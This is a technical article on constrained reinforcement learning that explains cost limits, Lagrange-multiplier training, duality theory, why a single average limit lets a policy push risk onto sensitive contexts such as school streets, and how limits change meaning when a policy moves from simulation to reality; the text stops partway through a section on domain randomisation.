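# Constrained reinforcement learning when the safety cost limit should depend on context

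## Constrained Markov decision processes and the fixed cost limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate count of the harm it does under a limit. Researchers apply it to robots, self-driving cars, power grids and language models. The designer normally picks the limit once, before training starts. A fixed limit is awkward when the acceptable amount of harm depends on the situation, so a growing set of methods try to let it vary. Most of them modify the same basic scheme, described below.

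### Reward, cost and the limit

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, such as the position and speed of a robot. The agent takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's policy π assigns a probability to each action in every state; in current systems it is usually a neural network. J_R(π) is the average total reward the agent receives when it follows π for an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Training changes π to increase J_R(π).

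A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number to each step, the cost c, and a cost limit d. The cost might be 1 whenever the robot touches something fragile and 0 otherwise. With J_C(π) for the expected total cost per episode, the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for the theory. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to illustrate the theory. Some papers discount, multiplying the reward and cost at step t by γ^t for some γ just below 1, and others don't. This choice changes what the limit d means. With a cost of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, however long the episode, while an undiscounted total over 1,000 steps can reach 1,000.

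A cost limit is easier to interpret and justify than a penalty weight, which the designer would use to subtract the cost from the reward before running ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated safety tasks, compares the two approaches using a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a limit, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The designer can defend that rate to a regulator, but can't tell what collision rate a weight of 3.7 would produce without training the car and measuring it.

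In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that no known formula converts a desired level of safety into the weight that produces it. They add that safety requirements tend to saturate, so that below some level of cost, further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer. A limit, unlike a weight, expresses this saturation.

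Results can be very sensitive to the weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. The robot incurred enormous costs when the weight on cost was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

Critics object that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the specification problem, because the designer still has to write a cost function and can get it wrong. Ray and colleagues reply that a system can learn costs from human data just as it can learn rewards, and that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" stays relevant whatever the robot is building. This is a fair defence of the cost function, but it does not address the limit d, because the same cost can be relevant in two places that need different limits.

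### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

The usual training method brings the weight back but lets it move. It combines reward, cost and limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty on each unit of cost. The algorithm searches for a saddle point of L by finding the policy that maximizes L for any given λ, and the λ that minimizes this maximum.

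It gets there by alternating. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. The algorithm then changes the policy to raise the expected total of r − λc, the reward minus the priced cost, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do. The limit plays no part in this step, since λd is the same for every policy. After that comes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a small step size and J_C is the average cost of the episodes just run. The Lagrange multiplier rises when J_C is above the limit and falls when it is below. It can't go below zero because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for incurring cost.

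If d = 25, λ = 0.50, η = 0.01 and the latest batch had an average cost of 40 per episode, the new multiplier is 0.50 + 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.65. For an unsafe step with a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 1, this lowers the net reward from 0.10 to −0.05, so the next policy update will discourage that step. If the average cost later drops to 20, λ falls to 0.60.

In theory, the policy should learn much faster than λ changes, so that it has time to adapt to each value of λ. In practice, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) update λ after every episode in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, while Tetteh and Fleming (2026) update it after every 20,000 steps in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*.

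Ray and colleagues combined this loop with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that restrains how far each update can change the policy, to create PPO-Lagrangian. Achiam and colleagues had introduced its main rival, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), two years earlier. CPO computes a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over. It approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the change in the network's parameters, caps the size of the change, and solves that small problem for the multiplier. If no permitted step satisfies the limit, it takes a step aimed only at lowering cost.

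CPO comes with a guarantee for every update, including those in the middle of training:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

In this bound, δ is the maximum size of the policy change, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions can alter expected future cost in the worst state. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee is weak, and staying within the cost limit depends in practice on how good the approximation is.

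Ray and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on 18 Safety Gym environments, scaling the results so that plain PPO, which ignores cost, scored 1 on both reward and cost above the limit. PPO-Lagrangian kept 0.24 of the reward and had 0.026 of the excess cost, while CPO kept 0.78 of the reward but had 0.59 of the excess cost. These results reversed Achiam and colleagues' 2017 finding that CPO enforces limits better, though the comparison left out a learned failure predictor that they had used to tighten the constraint. Both methods remain standard baselines. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes PPO-Lagrangian, and *OmniPiano* (2026), in which simulated robot hands play the piano, includes CPO.

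### Zero duality gap, and what λ measures

The original problem is to maximise over π the minimum of L over λ. If a policy breaks the limit, L falls to minus infinity as λ grows, so that policy cannot be optimal. If a policy respects the limit, the minimum is J_R(π). Training reverses the order and minimises over λ the maximum of L over π. The reversed problem has a value at least as high as the original's, and the difference is the duality gap. If the gap is large, training could settle on a λ that has little to do with the limit the designer set.

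*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Slater's condition requires at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below d. The Slater gap is the difference between d and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. The result is not obvious, because J_R and J_C are not concave or convex in the policy.

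The proof avoids this difficulty by describing each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, and a known theorem then implies that the gap is zero.

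Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The long route earns a reward of 10 at no cost, the middle route earns 17 at an expected cost of 20, and the short route earns 20 at an expected cost of 50. With a cost limit of d = 10, the best plan is to take the long and middle routes half the time each, for an average reward of 13.5. With d = 25, the best plan is to take the middle route five times in six and the short route otherwise, for an average reward of 17.5.

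The best achievable reward V(d) rises with the cost limit d at a slope of 0.35 up to d = 20 and 0.1 from there to d = 50, then stays flat. The optimal multiplier λ equals this slope. At d = 10, allowing one more unit of cost raises the best reward by 0.35, so λ = 0.35; at d = 25, it raises the best reward by only 0.1, so λ = 0.1. Past d = 50 the limit no longer binds and λ is zero. The right multiplier for one limit can therefore be badly wrong for another, even in the same environment.

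In the robot example, knowing the correct multiplier, λ = 0.1, is not enough to determine the correct policy. The middle and short routes are each worth exactly 15 after subtracting the weighted cost, so an agent trained on r − 0.1c has no reason to mix them in the right proportion. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which starts from the same duality theorem, is about overcoming such limits of learning from weighted rewards.

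For neural networks, the gap is small but not exactly zero. Paternain and colleagues bound it by a multiple of the network's error in representing policies, and they concede that common designs, which output only an action's mean and perhaps its variance, cannot represent every policy. The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and the gap is positive. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

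The steepness of the reward curve varies between tasks. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) traced reward curves for eight benchmark tasks by training policies at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10. They also trained PPO-Lagrangian at different cost limits. In a task where a simple robot drives to a series of goals past hazard zones, moving the limit from 10 to 25 raised the average reward from 6.6 to 22.8 and the measured cost from 9.1 to 25.5, or about one unit of reward per extra unit of cost. In a task where the robot circles inside a boundary, the same change in limit did not raise the reward (42.4 and 41.8).

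In other benchmarks, tighter limits mostly lowered reward, as expected. This happened to PPO-Lagrangian in *HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks that an agent solves from camera images. In *OmniPiano*, CPO earned less reward at limits of 4.32 and 14.4 than at 43.2 and 144. A second algorithm, CUP, hit the right keys least accurately at the loosest limit. V(d) can never fall as d rises, so this result probably reflects the training run, or a loose link between reward and accuracy, more than the true trade-off. Neither algorithm got its cost below the strictest limit within five million steps.

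### An average, and only once λ has settled

J_C(π) is an expectation, so the constraint limits the average cost across episodes, not the cost of any single episode. If a policy's episode costs follow a Poisson distribution with mean 25, it exactly meets a limit of 25, but about 45% of its episodes exceed that limit. The delivery robot at d = 25 also stays within its limit, even though it takes a route with an expected cost of 50 in one episode out of six. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to look for methods that keep the agent out of unsafe states altogether in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*.

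Real cost distributions can have much longer tails than the Poisson. Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO-Lagrangian at d = 25 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and tested the finished policies with the randomness in their actions switched off. Episode cost exceeded 25 in 18% of episodes on the easiest setting and 39% on the hardest. Most of these episodes were far over the limit, with costs above 100 in 14% of all episodes on the easiest setting and 31.6% on the hardest. Even if every other episode on the hardest setting had zero cost, the average there would be above 31, so those policies violated the constraint even on average.

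A designer who cares about individual episodes can instead cap the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some value, or cap the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. Ray and colleagues mention both options, but their experiments, like most later ones, constrain the expected cost.

Even the average cost is only reliably within the limit at the end of training, and perhaps not even then. While λ is still too low, the policy that maximises r − λc breaks the limit. In the running task, Achiam and colleagues found that a Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run properly. Cost then rose too fast for the multiplier to correct it in time. Starting λ very high avoids early violations but can reduce reward sharply, as it did when they started it at 1,000 for a simpler robot.

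The step size η is no easier to choose. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, a large η makes λ oscillate and a small one slows learning. The oscillation occurs because the update rule adds up past excess cost, so λ keeps rising until cost falls below the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses a method from control engineering that also adjusts λ according to the current excess and its rate of change.

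In *HASARD*, the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian consistently met its limits, while the ordinary version fluctuated around them. But in Spoor and colleagues' goal task, with a limit of 10, the PID version averaged a cost of 27.5 over the last 5% of training, compared with 9.1 for the ordinary version. They found no update rule that was best across tasks and limits.

### What is left of the limit after training

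After training, the designer keeps the policy network and discards λ. The network takes a state and returns action probabilities, but it does not take the cost limit d as an input. The limit affected training only through the updates to λ, and λ only through the penalized reward. Their effect remains as a general degree of caution spread across the network's parameters, so nobody can read the old limit from those parameters or enter a new one.

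A new limit therefore normally requires a new training run. Spoor and colleagues trained a separate policy for each limit they tested, as did *OmniPiano*. Training can also continue under the new limit instead of starting again. In one experiment in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, the limit rose from 10 to 35 after five million steps, and the cost then overshot unless λ also reacted to how fast the cost was rising. Either way, the agent has to gather more experience, including unsafe episodes, before anyone can rely on the new limit. Girstl and colleagues point out that changing the cost function causes the same problem, even when the reward stays the same. Some policies accept a new limit after training, but only because their designers trained them with the limit as an input.

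Ray and colleagues raised this issue in 2019, when they listed among their open problems whether an agent can adapt quickly to an environment with the same task but different safety requirements.

Benchmark designers have mostly not chosen d carefully, which matters if retraining takes a lot of time or compute. The limit of 25 used throughout this literature comes from Safety Gym, where Ray and colleagues list it alongside hyperparameters such as network sizes, without giving a reason. Episodes there last 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, so a limit of 25 allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps.

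By 2026 a cost limit of 25 had become a convention. *CRAX* calls a policy safe when its episodic cost stays below 25, and *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports results at "the commonly used budget of 25". Tetteh and Fleming use the same limit for driving, where the cost comes from collisions, while in another simulator it applies to time spent inside a hazard circle.

When researchers chose a limit other than 25, they seem to have done so partly because of what the robot could achieve. The 2020 work on PID control used 25 for a simple robot driving to goals, 50 for a wheeled robot pressing buttons and 200 for a four-legged robot pressing buttons. In the Safety Gym tests, PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25 had earned essentially no reward with the four-legged robot, so the limit was probably raised to let that robot learn. Spoor and colleagues say that people often set the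 limit arbitrarily, and they recommend limits for each of their eight tasks based on where the reward curve is steep and where it is flat. These limits make for a better test of algorithms, but they don't settle how much harm is acceptable, which Ray and colleagues deliberately kept out of the Safety Gym environments as a decision for the human designer.

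## What a single limit does when contexts differ

A single limit on the average cost works well enough if the episodes are similar. But a driving policy might train on both highways and streets beside schools, and people tolerate very different amounts of risk on the two. The context, x, is whatever differs between situations and affects how much cost is acceptable, such as the type of road, the patient in a hospital, or the prompt sent to a language model.

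### Three ways to write the limit

With J_C(π | x) for the expected total cost of policy π in context x, a designer could require any of these:

- an average limit: E_x[J_C(π | x)] ≤ d
- a uniform limit: J_C(π | x) ≤ d for every x
- separate limits: J_C(π | x) ≤ d(x) for every x

E_x is the average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. Standard training applies the limit to the average cost across contexts, even if the designer never considered them, because it updates the multiplier using J_C, the mean cost over the episodes the simulator produced.

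In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) treat each starting state as a separate context. They prove that a policy that meets a limit from every starting state also meets it on average, but a policy that meets it on average may exceed it from some states. The average cost doesn't show which ones. Similarly, a policy that meets the limit d(x) in each context has an average cost no higher than the average of the d(x), but keeping the average cost that low doesn't guarantee that the policy meets each limit.

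Some designers choose an average limit deliberately. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) had a program pick one of six controllers for a simulated drone after seeing its starting state and payload. The cost was how far the drone rose above its target height, and the limit was 1.75 cm on average over 600 starting states. In a second test, the program chose a building's thermostat schedule each day from the weather forecast, with discomfort limited to 10 kelvin-hours per day on average over 180 days. Pandit and colleagues point out that the best policy under such a limit may exceed the limit in some contexts if it stays below the limit in others. That may be fine for a drone with nothing above it, but it is less obviously fine for the people in the building, who could be cold for a week in January and comfortable for the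 rest of the winter.

### A highway and a school street

Suppose a car makes half its trips on highways and half on school streets. If its expected safety cost per trip is c, its reward is 20c − c² on the highway and 40c − c² on the school street. Both rewards rise at first because riskier driving saves time, then fall because very reckless driving wastes it. The school-street reward rises faster because a car driving very slowly has more time to save. Suppose also that the tolerable cost is 15 on the highway and 5 on the school street.

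A designer who has to supply one number might reasonably take the average of 15 and 5, and train with an average limit of 10. The best policy then has a cost of 5 on the highway and 15 on the school street. Its average cost is exactly 10, so the training log shows a satisfied constraint, while the school street gets three times its limit. Other requirements give different results:

| Requirement | Highway cost | School-street cost | Mean reward |
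|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 20 | 250 |
| Average limit of 10 | 5 | 15 | 225 |
| Uniform limit of 10 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Separate limits of 15 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 137.5 |
| Uniform limit of 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 |

A benchmark that reports only mean reward and mean cost would rank the average limit above the separate limits, since its mean reward is 225 instead of 137.5 and its mean cost stays within 10. But the highway trips earn less under the average limit (75 instead of 100). The whole advantage comes from the school street, where the car earns 375 instead of 175 by exceeding the street's own limit.

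Applying the strictest limit in every context is safe, and in this example it lowers mean reward by only 12.5 compared with separate limits. The loss is small because the highway curve is already fairly flat at a safety cost of 5.

Koopman and Widen, writing about how safe self-driving cars need to be, criticise reliance on a narrow measure of net risk. They list avoiding the transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups as a separate requirement from lowering overall risk. Regulators sometimes focus on a single context. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety agency opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over how they behave around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. The case concerns traffic law and is not evidence about how Waymo trains its cars, but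 a good record on highways would not resolve it.

### Why cost goes where it pays

Training with an average limit uses one Lagrange multiplier λ for both roads, so the policy maximises reward minus λc on each. The best highway cost satisfies 20 − 2c = λ, and the best school-street cost satisfies 40 − 2c = λ. As long as the car drives on both roads, the school-street cost is therefore 10 higher than the highway cost, whatever λ is. An average cost of 10 then requires a highway cost of 5 and a school-street cost of 15, with λ = 10.

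At that point, one more unit of cost would add 10 to the reward on either road. If it added more on the school street, the policy could raise its total reward by moving a unit of cost there from the highway, without changing the average cost. This calculation doesn't use the tolerable costs of 15 and 5, so they can't affect how the cost is divided between the roads.

An accountant would divide a scarce resource between departments in the same way, and operations researchers developed the method for that purpose. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls multipliers "fail-safe", meaning that any solution found with them is a true solution. Here too, 225 is the highest mean reward at an average cost of 10. An owner of fuel or money is happy for it to go wherever it earns most. But harm falls on particular people, and a quiet highway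 does not protect the children on the school street.

Tightening the average limit is a poor remedy. At an average limit of 5, the best policy gives up highway driving and still has a cost of 10 on the school street, twice the tolerable level. To bring that cost down to 5, the designer must lower the average limit to 2.5, where λ = 30. The car gets no reward on the highway, and the mean reward is 87.5.

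*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern when one multiplier covers many states: the policy becomes too cautious in safe states and stays unsafe in dangerous ones.

The separate limits need two multipliers. On the highway λ = 0, because the car would choose a cost of 10 anyway and a limit of 15 doesn't bind. On the school street λ = 30, the slope of the reward curve at a cost of 5. The Lagrangian becomes

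L(π, λ) = E_x[J_R(π | x) − λ(x)(J_C(π | x) − d(x))]

and each λ(x) rises or falls according to the cost in its own context. The multipliers can differ far more than the limits do. When Pandit and colleagues tightened the drone's average overshoot limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, a factor of four, the optimal multiplier went from 0.11 to 6.04.

Giving the policy the context as an input does not solve the problem. In the driving example, the policy trained under the average limit already receives the road type and uses it to put more cost on the school street. *Multinomial Subset Routing with Sum-Max Rewards and Operational Constraints* (2026) uses a separate learner for each context, but the learners share one multiplier, so the algorithm controls only the aggregate cost. The paper compares the algorithm's reward with that of the best policy that meets the constraint in every context, which is a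 stricter requirement than the algorithm itself has to meet.

A designer might instead divide the cost by d(x), so that 1 is the limit on either road. This helps only partly, because the highway's unused allowance can still offset an excess beside the school. If the rescaled cost has to average at most 1, the best policy has a cost of 6 on the highway and 8 on the school street. With one multiplier, only a weight of zero on highway cost would produce the right answer, and the designer would need the two separate multipliers to know that.

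With two road types, the training program can store one λ for each. When contexts vary continuously, as with speeds and distances, it needs a neural network that takes the context and outputs λ. When Ma and colleagues trained such a network, the training visibly oscillated. Zhang and colleagues blame the way networks generalise. Each overshoot of λ spreads to neighbouring states, so safe places near a hazard get penalised too. Once the policy stops visiting a state, the network can also lose a penalty that is still needed there.

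To fix this, they add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting. They also compute the value the multiplier should have in each state and train the network to match it, instead of updating the network's parameters in proportion to the violation.

### When the mix of contexts changes

Whether a policy meets an average limit depends on how often each context comes up. The policy with costs of 5 on the highway and 15 on the school street breaks the limit of 10 in a district where school streets make up 80% of trips, because its average cost there is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 13. In a district where 80% of trips are on the highway, its average cost is 7, which meets the limit. The car's driving is the same in every district, so a child on a school street faces the same risk in each.

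Retraining in the new district would restore the average, but an average limit protects a sensitive context less the rarer that context is. If a fraction p of trips are on school streets, the best policy under an average limit of 10 has a cost of 10 − 10p on the highway and 20 − 10p on the school street. When 80% of trips are on school streets, the costs are 2 on the highway and 12 on the school street. When only 5% are, the costs are 9.5 and 19.5, and 19.5 is almost what the car would incur on the school street with no limit at all.

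A limit that applies in every context doesn't depend on how often each context occurs. Pandit and colleagues prove guarantees for both average limits and limits in every context. They study contextual bandits, where each round has a single decision instead of a sequence. Their guarantee for an average limit assumes that contexts arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that the learner can compute averages over it. The guarantee for a limit in every context holds for any sequence of contexts, even one that an adversary picks.

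Enforcing the cost limit in every context requires Slater's condition to hold in each one, not just on average. In practice, a known safe fallback controller should satisfy this condition. Such a controller often exists. For example, a car can usually slow down or stop.

In some states, no policy can meet the limit. Ma and colleagues use the example of emergency braking with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s then needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 30 metres away under any policy. The Lagrange multiplier for such a state keeps growing for as long as training continues, so Ma and colleagues treat a very large multiplier as a sign that no policy can meet the limit there. Under an average limit, the policy would have to offset the cost of these states by incurring less cost in others.

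### One limit for six robot tasks

The driving example has invented numbers. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, provide real ones for a uniform limit, in a paper mainly about learning costs from human comparisons. They trained policies on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, first with a limit chosen for each task and then with a limit of 20 on all of them. In three tasks a simulated body runs and incurs cost for going too fast. In the other three (Goal, Push and Button) a robot has to reach targets without hitting obstacles. These are the results for PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs:

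| Task | Task's own limit | Reward (cost) at own limit | Reward (cost) at limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2619 (4.8) | 2803 (20.8) |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3057 (4.9) | 3075 (19.5) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5876 (5.0) | 6248 (19.7) |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 (20.7) | 23.5 (20.7) |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 (36.2) | 1.81 (19.8) |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 (38.3) | 2.62 (18.5) |

In Push and Button, reward fell by 62% and 71% respectively, to near zero. The three other algorithms in the comparison did not do meaningfully better on these tasks, and one ended with a negative reward in Button. In the running tasks, the looser limit let cost rise about fourfold and increased reward by 1% to 7%. The 18-point gain in Walker2d is much smaller than the spread of 142 that Li and colleagues report at the task's own limit, so it may just be noise.

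A limit of 20 is close to 18.3, the average of the six task limits, so it was too strict for two tasks and needlessly loose for three. Each task had its own policy and multiplier, so none of this harm came from averaging across tasks.

Training a single policy on all six tasks under an average limit would also shift cost towards the running tasks because of how their rewards are scaled, unless the designer rescaled them. The shared multiplier would weigh raw reward against cost at the same rate in every task. Between the two limits, HalfCheetah gained about 11.5 of reward per unit of cost, while Push gained about 0.18. Most of that difference comes from the units, since running earns thousands of points and pushing a box earns a handful.

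Li and colleagues scaled the task-specific limits in the table with the difficulty of each task, because a uniform limit does not constrain the agent in easy tasks and cannot be met in hard ones. Like the limits that Spoor and colleagues recommend, these limits serve to test algorithms and are not a model for d(x). Choosing limits by how much cost the agent needs to incur to do well would give the school street the higher limit of the two roads.

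### When the policy cannot observe the context

Separate limits are harder to satisfy if the policy doesn't know which context it is in, because it then has to meet every limit with the same behavior. If that behavior produces the same cost on both roads, the policy has to obey the stricter limit, 5, and earns a mean reward of 125. Knowing the road type would raise the mean reward by 12.5. If the same driving causes twice as much cost beside a school, the policy has to keep its highway cost down to 2.5 to stay within 5 on the school street, and the mean reward drops to about 109.

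Under an average limit, knowing the context can increase the danger to the people who need protection. A policy that can't tell the roads apart, and has the same cost on both, would settle at 10 on each. Once it can tell them apart, the school-street cost rises to 15. Better sensors therefore make the car more dangerous near schools, unless each context has its own limit.

The context can also change during an episode, as when a trip leaves the highway and passes a school. With a single limit on the whole trip, low cost on the highway could offset high cost beside the school. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) covers such episodes by setting a separate limit θ(s) for each state and applying it to the expected future cost at every point the agent can reach.

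In one example, the agent starts in one of two equally likely states, one with a cost limit of 0 and the other with a limit of 1. Both lead to the same third state, which also has a limit of 1. There the agent can take a safe action, with no reward and no cost, or a risky one, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A policy based only on the current state must treat the third state the same way regardless of where the agent started. Any chance of taking the risky action would violate the limit of 0, so the agent must always take the safe action and gets no reward. A policy that also uses the starting state can take the risky action only when the agent started in the state with a limit of 1, which gives an average discounted reward of γ/2, where γ is the discount factor.

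Memory also makes the computation easier. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. With memory, their algorithm runs in polynomial time and gets within any chosen margin of the best reward, with violations as small as the designer likes. The agent stores two numbers instead of its whole history. They are the reward and the cost it should still expect from the current state onwards, and it updates them after each step.

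## Moving a trained policy and its limit to a new environment

Designers usually train a policy in a simulator or laboratory and then use it somewhere else with the same cost limit d. This can go wrong in three ways. The policy may incur more cost in the new environment than it did in training. The limit d may mean something different there, because episodes are longer or cost is measured in other units. And d may be the wrong amount of harm to allow there, even if the policy meets it.

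### What the number measures after a move

The usual undiscounted limit of 25 allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of the steps of a 1,000-step episode. If the robot's new job has 4,000-step episodes, the same limit allows contact in only about 0.6% of steps, and keeping the 2.5% rate requires a limit of 100.

Discounted limits depend less on episode length and more on how often the controller acts. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps per second, the discounted total mostly covers the next five seconds, but at 100 steps per second it covers only one. The designer needs γ = 0.998 to cover five seconds again. That raises the largest possible total from 100 to 500, so the limit has to rise fivefold. A discounted limit is also easy to mistake for an undiscounted one. A discounted limit of 25 with γ = 0.99 allows contact in about a quarter of steps, ten times the rate that an undiscounted limit of 25 allows in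 Safety Gym.

The choice of limit also depends on the units of the cost. In *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a remote-controlled car that hits an obstacle incurs a cost equal to its kinetic energy, so a car twice as heavy incurs twice the cost at the same speed. Doubling the limit d would allow the heavier car as many of these collisions as before, while keeping d unchanged would allow it the same total impact energy.

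The density of hazards raises a similar choice. Suppose a robot touches one in every hundred fragile shelves it passes, and its safety cost doubles because its new warehouse has twice as many shelves. If the limit d stays the same, the robot has to halve its rate of contact per shelf. If d doubles, the robot can behave as before, but the owner accepts twice the damage. The owner can't choose between these limits by arithmetic alone.

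Cost data can't determine that choice either. A delivery robot would produce the same log of contacts in two hospital corridors with the same layout and traffic, even if one were outside an intensive care unit. Any rule that computes d from the log would therefore give both corridors the same limit. To set a stricter limit outside intensive care, the rule needs some other input, such as who is in the corridor and how badly a bump could hurt them. The designer could instead count each contact there as 5, but choosing that number would also require information from outside the log. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from the premise that agents need "constraints appropriate to the environment around them". In most later work on transfer, the new limit is given and the question is whether the policy will meet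 it.

### How much cost a small simulator error can add

The basic tool is the simulation lemma, which bounds the difference between a policy's cost in a simulator and its cost in reality. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proves the version used here. Let P(s′|s,a) be the real probability of moving to state s′ from state s after action a, and P̃(s′|s,a) the simulated one. Let V(s) be the policy's expected discounted cost in reality, starting from s.

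Imagine running the policy in the simulator for t steps and in reality from then on. Switching one step later replaces a single real transition with a simulated one. Adding up the effects of all these replacements gives the whole difference in cost:

J_C(real) − J_C(simulated) = γ/(1−γ) · E[Σ_s′ (P(s′|s,a) − P̃(s′|s,a)) V(s′)]

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with early steps weighted more heavily. The total variation distance between P and P̃ is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Call its average over the same states and actions ε. V lies between 0 and c_max/(1−γ), where c_max is the largest cost of one step, so the sum inside the expectation averages at most ε·c_max/(1−γ). Therefore

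J_C(real) ≤ J_C(simulated) + γ·c_max·ε/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the extra term is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9. To be sure of meeting a discounted limit of 25 in reality, the designer has to train with a limit of 15.1. A mismatch of 0.001 in the starting states would add at most another 0.1.

A discounted episode has an effective length of about 100 steps, so an error with probability 0.001 per step happens about 0.1 times. Each error can add a cost of up to 100, so the expected added cost is at most about 10, consistent with the 9.9.

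The bound is nearly exact in the worst case. Suppose the real environment has a trap that the simulator lacks, the policy falls into it with probability 0.001 per step, and every step in the trap costs 1. The extra discounted cost is about 9.0. Over an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps, the trap would add about 368.

Most errors do less damage. If a wrong transition only sends the robot through a hazard zone for 20 steps, V varies by at most 20 between states, and the extra term falls from 9.9 to 1.98. But a designer rarely knows this in advance, and the general correction soon becomes unusable as ε grows. At ε = 0.0025 it leaves a training limit of 0.25, and at a slightly larger ε the limit would have to be negative. A discounted limit of 2.5, closer to the usual 2.5% of steps, is smaller than even the 9.9 correction.

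Total variation also exaggerates small differences between physical systems. Two deterministic simulators with slightly different masses predict slightly different positions, but the total variation distance between those predictions is 1, the maximum. Random noise in the motion reduces this distance by making the predictions overlap.

Where engineers know the source of the mismatch, they can measure it more directly. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, trained a drone policy on a model in which the drone takes any commanded tilt at once. In use, a separate controller has to turn the drone, and it lags behind the command. If the policy stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ in the simple model, it stays safe in the full one with probability at least

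1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

Here e₀ is the initial tracking error and D bounds the total change in the commands. A small α means errors shrink quickly, a small β means each command change adds little error, and L measures how strongly the tilt affects the drone's movement. Rabiei and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit to compensate for the last term.

They tested the policy in simulation from 100 starting positions for each controller setting. The drone left the safe region only with slow, poorly damped controllers, which also had the highest tracking error. This agrees with the direction of the bound, but they report no value for the bound to compare with the measured failure rates. The limit also has different meanings in the proof and the experiment. The proof requires the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to stay below δ, whereas the training program divides that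 number by the episode length before comparing it with δ = 0.025, which allows many times more unsafe steps.

### Why averaging over simulators underestimates cost

Engineers seldom know ε, so they usually take the precaution of domain randomisation. They train the policy in many simulated variants of the environment, with masses, friction or motor strength drawn at random, so that it tolerates differences between the simulation and the real environment. When training includes a cost limit, normally only the average cost over the variants has to stay within d.

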